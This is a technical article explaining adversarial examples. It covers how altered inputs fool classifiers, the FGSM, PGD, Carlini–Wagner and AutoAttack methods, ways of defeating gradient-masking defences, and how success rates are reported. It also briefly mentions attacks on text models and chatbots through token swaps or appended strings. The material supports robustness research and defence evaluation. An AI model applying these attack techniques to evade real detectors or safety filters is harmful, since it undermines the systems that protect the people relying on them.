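# Adversarial examples on continuous and discrete inputs: attack methods and how often they succeed

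## What an adversarial example is, and how continuous and discrete inputs differ

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. In the standard case, an attacker changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) then mislabels the picture, for example as an ostrich. Researchers have also built adversarial examples against speech recognisers, spam filters, malware detectors and chatbots. Adversarial examples are one part of adversarial machine learning, a field that also studies poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and the theft of private data from models. An attacker using adversarial examples controls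 only the input to a model that has already been trained.

A continuous input consists of numbers that can change by small amounts, such as pixel brightness or sound pressure. A discrete input consists of symbols from a finite set, such as characters, words or program instructions. An attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter but can't change the word "refund" by one per cent. Researchers therefore attack the two kinds of input with different methods, and the resulting success rates are hard to compare.

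### The search problem

Every trained model comes with a loss, a number that is small when the output matches the right answer and large when it does not. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input. Write x for the original input, y for the right answer, L(x′, y) for the loss on an altered input x′, and A(x) for the set of altered inputs the attacker may use. The attack is then a search:

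maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in A(x)

Any x′ in A(x) that the model gets wrong is an adversarial example. The attacker wants a wrong label but maximises the loss, because the loss changes gradually and can guide the search, while the label changes all at once. This form describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong output. A targeted attack seeks a particular output t and minimises L(x′, t) instead.

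The formula is the same for pictures and for sentences. The set A(x) is not.

| | Images and sound | Text and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed set A(x) | every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and all values in the valid range | every sequence that the permitted edits can make from x |
| Shape | a ball of radius ε around x | a finite list |
| Limit | the perturbation budget ε | the number and kind of edits |

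The perturbation is the difference x′ − x, the bars stand for some measure of its size, and the budget ε is the largest size an attack may use. An attack can instead fix the outcome and minimise the size of the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took this approach in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), looking for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a chosen label while every pixel stays between black and white. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), fixed the budget and pushed the model's "malicious" score as low as they could. They did not stop at the first success because a defender can catch a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary by moving the boundary slightly.

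### Measuring the size of a change

Take an image of three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and suppose an attacker changes them to 108, 150 and 196. The changes are +8, 0 and −4. Three measures of their size are in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, here 8.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(8² + 0² + 4²) = √80, or about 8.9.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that changed, here 2.

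The measures can rank perturbations differently. Raising only the third pixel by 50 gives a smaller ℓ0 size than before (1) but a much larger ℓ∞ size (50). A fourth measure, ℓ1, adds up the absolute changes (12 in the earlier example).

Researchers usually divide brightness by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions such as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Under ℓ∞, every pixel value can change by up to this amount at once. A 32 by 32 colour picture holds 3,072 numbers, and if all of them change by 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74. An ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and notes that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. These measures are popular because they are easy to compute with.

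### Small steps and large ones

Most attacks on continuous inputs rely on the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input number changes. An attacker can raise an image's loss by brightening pixels whose rate is positive and darkening those whose rate is negative. These rates are accurate only close to the current image, so the attacker makes a small change, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

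Strictly speaking, an image file is discrete too, because it stores pixel values as whole numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues that researchers should measure distances between these whole-number images, not between the fractional ones their attacks compute. At ε = 8/255, each stored value has up to 17 allowed values: itself, eight above and eight below, with fewer near pure black or white. But these values are ordered, and neighbouring ones have nearly the same effect on the model. An attacker can therefore treat pixel values as continuous, follow the gradient and round at the end. Rounding changes a pixel value by at most half a brightness level, a sixteenth of the maximum allowed change.

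Unlike continuous inputs, text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The calculation is continuous from the embedding onwards, so an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient there and learn which way to move the embedding to raise the loss. But the attacker has to submit another token. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens supplies only 32,000 points in the embedding space, and there may be none close by in the useful direction. Tokens with consecutive numbers in the vocabulary, such as 4,512 and 4,513, may also have unrelated meanings.

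Biggio and colleagues noted in 2013 that gradient methods pass through infeasible regions when the input space is discrete, and they proposed choosing the permitted neighbour whose change lines up best with the gradient. Another approach is to relax the text by replacing each token with a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, did this for a classifier of financial news with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Their main setting put 99.994% of the weight on the original token, which is close to real text, but such a blend hardly responds to small adjustments. They had to lower the weight to about 42% for the experiment that tested how far their gradient predictions held, and no sentence corresponds to that blend. A smoother relaxation makes the gradient more useful but moves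 the result further from anything a person could type.

The size of each change to the input affects how hard an attack is more than the number of possible inputs does. In a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000, each position has 31,999 alternatives, which makes about 640,000 single swaps, few enough to try them all. Two swaps at once give about 195 billion texts, and changing all 20 positions freely gives 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The 32-by-32 colour picture, with 17 allowed values for each of its 3,072 numbers, has far more allowed versions, about 10³⁷⁸⁰, yet it is normally easier to attack. In an image, a small change to the input makes a small and predictable change to the loss, and thousands of such changes add up. A single token swap can change the loss a lot, in a direction that the gradient did not predict.

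The distinction between continuous and discrete inputs is one of degree. Swapping "film" for "movie" is a fairly small step, and many attacks on text classifiers use only swaps of that sort. These swaps must preserve meaning, which none of the pixel measures captures. Inserting "not", for example, changes one token but reverses the meaning of the sentence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set the limit with a second embedding model that measures how similar two texts are, so the attacker relies on the two models disagreeing. An attacker who disguises a malicious PDF must keep the file working, which in practice means adding content and rarely removing any. In some attacks on chatbots, by contrast, the attacker appends a string to a request and can fill it with any tokens, so all 10⁹⁰ possible strings are available.

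### What the attacker knows

An attacker's search method also depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, so one backward pass gives the rate of change for every input number. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all. If the outputs include scores, meaning the model's confidence in each label, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time slightly and measuring how the scores change. The naive version of this takes about 3,000 queries for a single step on the small colour picture. If the model returns only its final decision, most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes.

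A transfer attack avoids most or all queries to the target model. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model they control, then submits it to the target, hoping the target makes the same mistake.

These terms broadly follow the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though NIST (2025) defines white-box access more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data. It calls anything between white-box and black-box access grey-box, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. It also reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so attackers can do far better than the naive figure above.

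On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft successor to its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026), open for comment until 18 December. Like the 2025 edition, the draft sorts attacks by learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its emphasis has moved to agents, which are models that act through software tools, and according to NIST (2026) it has a new index for attacks on them. NIST also now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI".

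| Family of attack | Input | Usual access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient steps | continuous | weights |
| Score-based search | either | scores |
| Decision-based search | either | final decisions |
| Transfer from a surrogate | either | none, or some queries |
| Physical objects | continuous | weights, or a surrogate's |
| Word and character changes | discrete | scores or weights |
| Program rewriting | discrete | scores or weights |
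| Token search | discrete | weights, or a surrogate's |

### Counting successes

Papers mostly report two figures, which are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then 30%. The attack success rate is 67% if only the 90 count as attempts, but 70% if all 100 do, because the ten images the model already got wrong then count as successes. Partly for this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires papers to report clean accuracy, which is accuracy without an attack.

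With targeted attacks, the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy need not add up to 100%, even over the same images. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports an attack on a model trained to resist adversarial examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at ε = 16/255, the attack produced the chosen label 98.6% of the time, and the model gave the correct label 0.6% of the time. In the remaining 0.8%, the model gave some other wrong label, which would have counted as a success for an untargeted attack. Producing a chosen label is harder than causing any error, so a high success rate is stronger evidence of weakness when the attack is targeted. For the same reason, resisting only targeted attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting untargeted ones.

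Results also depend on what counts as one attempt. If each try at a chatbot has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, then at least one of ten tries will succeed 65% of the time, and a paper could report either number. For universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that work on many inputs, the choice of test inputs also matters. A fair test uses inputs that were not used to build the perturbation.

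Some papers don't report a success rate. An attack with no fixed budget can nearly always succeed eventually, so the size of the change it needed is more informative. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports accuracy at a fixed ε for ℓ∞ and the median perturbation size for the other measures. It sets the ℓ∞ budget separately for each model so that the best attack leaves roughly 50% accuracy. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but the resulting accuracies can't be used to judge which model is safer.

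A claim of robustness can be tested only if it states the model's accuracy under attack, the limit on changes to the input, and the attacker's access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An adversarial example proves that a change within the allowed limits can make the model get a particular input wrong. Anyone with access to the model can check this. A failed search shows only that the inputs it tried did not fool the model, and others in the allowed set still might.

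Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out how much a run of failures can establish. If an attack fails in all of 100 independent trials, its success rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that attack procedure. Ruling out every possible attack by testing candidates would require covering the allowed region so densely that no adversarial example could lie between them, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the input can vary. A short finite list, however, can be checked completely. Trying all 640,000 single swaps in a 20-token text and finding no adversarial example proves that no single swap works. Doing the same for two swaps is already a very large computation, and checking 10⁹⁰ sequences is infeasible. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for some models and small budgets, but most published figures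 come from attacks that stopped finding adversarial examples.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds, and applied it to more than 50 models from 35 published defences. In almost every case, AutoAttack found the model less robust than the original paper had reported, without being adapted to the individual defences.

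*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a simple way to detect a faulty attack, which is to raise the perturbation budget and check that the success rate rises with it until it reaches 100%. A working attack must eventually reach 100%, because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn any image plain grey. A success rate that levels off below 100% indicates a faulty attack, however robust the model is.

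### Where the idea came from

Research on adversarial examples began before the first papers on attacks against deep neural networks, though many people date the field from those papers' appearance at a conference in 2014. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls this a misconception, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of research, finds it still widespread. NIST traces early forms of evasion to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. The early attacks on spam filters were on discrete inputs. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed that small changes to the wording of spam could get it past the simple linear filters of the time, and Lowd and Meek studied similar attacks soon afterwards.

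In 2013 two groups independently found that gradients could be used to construct adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues attacked both continuous and discrete inputs. On images of handwritten digits, they made a linear classifier label a 3 as a 7 while keeping the total change in brightness under 5,000 levels across 784 pixels. Their more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the detectors classified by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With the detectors set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a surrogate on only 100 files did only slightly worse. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with the first optimisation-based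 evasion attack, before adversarial examples were discovered in deep networks.

The same experiments gave early evidence that an attack can fail because its search gets stuck, even when the detector can be evaded. Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors because their score was almost flat over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped before making much progress. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards the harmless ones, the search could continue and many more attacks succeeded.

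Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, report that for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they could find a misclassified image very close to the original. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two brightness levels out of 255. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes reduced a model's accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times stronger left the digits hardly readable but the model still got 51% of them right. The effect depended on the direction of the change, and random sampling almost never finds such a direction.

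Szegedy and colleagues also tested adversarial digits built on one model against other models, and the error rates ran from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Some of those models were linear classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that many readers had taken the results for a flaw peculiar to deep networks, although linear models have the same problem. As a remedy, Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made against the model during training to its training data. The test error of a small digit classifier fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with ordinary regularisation. They measured this error on ordinary digits, so the result did not yet show that the method makes a model harder to attack.

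## Image classifiers attacked with the model's gradients

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain how changes too small to see can alter a label. Write the score as w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation η changes it by w·η. If the attacker can move every input by at most ε, the best choice is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, each by the full amount, so η = ε sign(w). The score then rises by

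w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of inputs.

Suppose m is 0.01. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and at ε = 8/255 the attacker can raise the score by about 0.96. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 inputs, and the attacker can raise the score by about 23.6 even at half the budget, 4/255. The ℓ∞ budget limits each input separately, so the possible rise grows with the number of inputs. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. On the smaller picture, adding or subtracting 8/255 at random from each input typically shifts the score by about 0.017, which is 55 times less than the attacker achieves.

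The example probably overstates the effect because it holds m fixed, while models with more inputs tend to give each one less weight. If the weights are proportional to 1/√n, 49 times as many inputs still raise the attacker's effect at the same ε, but sevenfold instead of 49-fold.

### Do larger pictures make attacks easier?

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this on real networks. They took three image datasets (vegetable seeds, food, and images from ten AI generators) and shrank every image to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, to vary the number of inputs while keeping the content the same. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly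 before the attack.

Larger pictures needed smaller changes to fool the network. From the smallest to the largest size, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on food pictures and more than twentyfold on AI-generated ones. The typical change per pixel fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels on food pictures and from about 2.1 to under half a level on generated ones. A change of under half a level would partly disappear when the attacker saved the picture with whole-number pixel values.

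These results agree with the linear argument on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Going from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels multiplies the number of inputs, n, by 39. In a linear model, the required mean squared change would then fall by a factor of about 1,500 if the weights stayed constant, or by a factor of 39 if they shrank in proportion to 1/√n. The networks' vulnerability grew by less than either factor.

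Some theorists offer a geometric explanation instead. In a space with very many dimensions, almost every point in an evenly spread cloud lies close to its edge, so almost every picture would lie close to a wrong label whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real pictures do not meet the condition for this, because each class occupies a tiny share of the space, and that share shrinks at least exponentially as the pictures grow. When they put their measurements into one of the theorems, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative and therefore uninformative. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the trend.

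Most image networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, more than a line in a random direction does, so the linear argument is wrong to assume that the network is a single linear function near the picture. Yet *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the score of the attacker's chosen label rose almost linearly along such lines, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of two datasets. The two findings are compatible because many short pieces can add up to a nearly straight path. A gradient that keeps pointing roughly the right way is enough for an attacker.

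### One step: the fast gradient sign method

In a linear model the gradient of the score is simply w. For a network, Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced w with the gradient of the loss at the original picture, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its rates is positive or negative. If the rates for the three-pixel image from the previous section, with brightness 100, 150 and 200, are +0.3, −0.001 and −2, a budget of 8 levels gives the adversarial image 108, 142, 192. The middle pixel hardly affects L, but it still moves by the full 8 levels because this doesn't increase the ℓ∞ size of the change. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(x, t) instead.

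FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it made a shallow linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images and a deeper network mislabel 89.4%. At this ε, each pixel can change by up to 64 brightness levels, which is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. Changing each pixel of a photograph by about one level was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

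The method takes one large step based on the gradient at the starting point. This approach is exact for a linear classifier with two labels, but in a deep network the gradient may change during the step, which matters most when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner compared several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network Inception v3 had classified correctly, and counted successes regardless of the size of the change. The table gives the success rates from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with the average ℓ∞ size of the successful changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

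| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Repeated small FGSM steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

On this undefended network, a single step that changed the image by about one brightness level was enough to cause some error. A single step almost never produced a chosen label, even with no limit on ε, because the path to that label did not follow a straight line in the initial gradient direction. Taking smaller steps solved most of this problem.

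### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. For example, a pixel that starts at 100, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can come back down, which can't happen in FGSM because it takes only one step.

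Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated FGSM in this way. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started each run from a random point within the budget. The loss has many peaks in that region, so a run might end on a low one. To test how likely this was, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image, for five images from each of two datasets. The runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out an isolated higher peak, and later work showed that PGD can fail badly when the loss or the step size doesn't suit the model.

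### Training against the attack

If an attack takes little enough compute to run during training, developers can use it to harden the model. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary loss and loss on newly generated FGSM examples, which reduced its error rate on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as expected from the cancelling argument.

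This defence worked against the attack that produced the training examples. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and show no resistance to PGD. They therefore wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

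θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a correct direction for improving the weights. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because the networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in the experiments.

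CIFAR-10, the usual test for such models, consists of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Mądry and colleagues trained on it with seven PGD steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8. The resulting accuracies depended on the attack:

| Attack on the trained network, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
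| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the robust accuracy by ten percentage points. Testing with a surrogate can also mislead, since the examples in the last row, which were built on an undefended copy, barely lowered accuracy. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, a hardened network kept 93.2% accuracy against an attack of 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

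Robustness also required more capacity. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned the same label to every picture when trained against PGD. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures with ordinary training, and about eight points less when trained against PGD.

### A different loss: the Carlini–Wagner attack

A year before Mądry's paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner worked on a different weakness of gradient attacks, the loss function. Most attacks used the training loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right label. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. When the model is very confident, softmax is almost flat, so changes in the picture may still change the logits but hardly change the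 probabilities, and the gradient is close to zero.

For the targeted attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they measured success on the logits Z instead:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

This is the gap between the best-scoring other label and the target t. It falls to zero when the target draws level. The constant κ lets the attacker ask for a wider lead, and at κ = 0 the search is content once the label changes. The full attack looks for the smallest sufficient change in the ℓ2 sense:

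minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

The search adjusts u, which can take any value, and the tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, whereas PGD has to clip pixels after each step. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching the target label. The search barely changes the picture if c is too small, and changes it more than necessary if c is too large. The attack tries 20 values of c by binary search and takes up to 10,000 gradient steps for each.

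Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on MNIST. Two of them differed only in whether they used probabilities or logits. With random target labels and against the same classifier, the probability version succeeded on 44% of images and the logit version on 100%. A researcher who tried only the probability version might have reported that the model resisted more than half of the attacks.

They also built attacks for ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Gradient descent can't minimise ℓ0 directly, so the ℓ0 attack starts with every pixel free to change, runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can't succeed. On ImageNet it changed 410 pixels on average to reach a random target label, about 0.5% of the picture. Gradient descent on ℓ∞ tends to swing back and forth between two large pixel changes, because ℓ∞ depends only on the largest change. The ℓ∞ attack therefore penalises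 every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold step by step. All three attacks succeeded on every test picture, measured after rounding pixels to whole brightness levels and, where necessary, running a search that alters one pixel at a time. For random targets, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet, well below the limits of 8/255 and 4/255 that researchers now commonly use for the two datasets.

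### Gradient masking

A model's predictions can be so confident that its gradient is useless for finding adversarial examples, even though many still exist near its inputs. This is called gradient masking. The best-known early case was defensive distillation. Its inventors trained a network with the logits divided by a "temperature" of 100, trained a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then ran the second network without dividing its logits. They reported that the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

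The second network had simply learned to produce much larger logits. Their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482, so the computer rounded the softmax probabilities to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient vanished. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits again, made two other small changes to a standard attack and produced the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later logit-based attack succeeded on all of them. Distillation did make the necessary changes somewhat larger. For random targets, their average ℓ2 size rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Shrinking the logits did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

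Two years later Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that had appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. As they report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the three ways in which such defences hide the gradient, and each has a known remedy:

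- **Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding pixels to a few coarse levels. The attacker runs the real step forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness, for example when the defence resizes each picture at random. A single gradient then describes only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradients over many.
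- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as a defence that passes the picture through a network again and again to clean it. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient need not travel back through the whole chain.

A defence that hides its gradient often shows signs of doing so. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse. A similar sign is that a single FGSM step beats many smaller steps. Researchers use a list of five such signs as a test that a defence must pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can show none of the signs and still owe its results to a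 hidden gradient. An attack adapted to the defence provides better evidence than the checklist.

### AutoAttack

Adapting an attack to a defence takes skill and time, and researchers who test their own defences have little reason to keep trying to break them. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack so that anyone could run a strong test without tuning it. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and add that most papers had used only PGD or weaker related attacks. AutoAttack combines four attacks to address these problems.

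**APGD with cross-entropy** chooses its own step size. It begins with very large steps of 2ε to explore the allowed region. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement:

z = Π(xₜ + ηₜ∇L(xₜ)), and then xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

Here ηₜ is the current step size. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD does. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shrinking intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the last check did not reduce the step size and the best loss has not improved since.

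**APGD with the DLR loss** repairs the vanishing gradient. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the right label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the right label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4. The DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the DLR is still −0.5, whereas the probability of the right label goes from 0.95 to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids softmax but still grows with the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disturb it as well. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and tries nine target labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet:

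DLRₜ = −(z_y − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

**FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within a budget. It treats the boundary between the right label y and another label t as flat near the current picture x:

zₜ(x) − z_y(x) + (∇zₜ(x) − ∇z_y(x))·(x′ − x) = 0

It moves to that surface, pulls the result back towards the original picture and repeats. AutoAttack again tries nine target labels.

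**Square Attack** is a black-box search with 5,000 queries per picture, and it guards against hidden gradients because it uses none.

In Croce and Hein's comparisons, changing PGD's loss strengthened the attack far more than automating its step size. Over 43 models designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and using the DLR loss as well lowered it to 48.53%. The DLR loss was also more consistent than the Carlini–Wagner loss, which did up to 21 points worse on some models and never more than 5 points better. In the full evaluation, AutoAttack left the robust accuracy of 13 models more than ten points below the published figures.

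### Where success rates stand

Gradient attacks fool undefended classifiers almost every time. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that stronger attacks have not broken. In tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, it produced the most robust network in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and image size, ahead of image compression and noise removal.

The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks the progress of such defences, using AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust model in each of the four categories uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already hardened network. The attack success rates below count only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy falls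 from 93.6% to 75.28%, so the success rate is (93.6 − 75.28) / 93.6, or about 20%.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% | 96.08% |
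| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% | 91.00% |

By the same calculation, 20-step PGD flipped 48% of the correct answers of Mądry's network in 2017. AutoAttack is a stronger test, so defenses on CIFAR-10 have improved since then. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, AutoAttack still flips two in five correct answers. The rates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are similar, but the ImageNet budget is half as large, so the two problems aren't necessarily equally hard.

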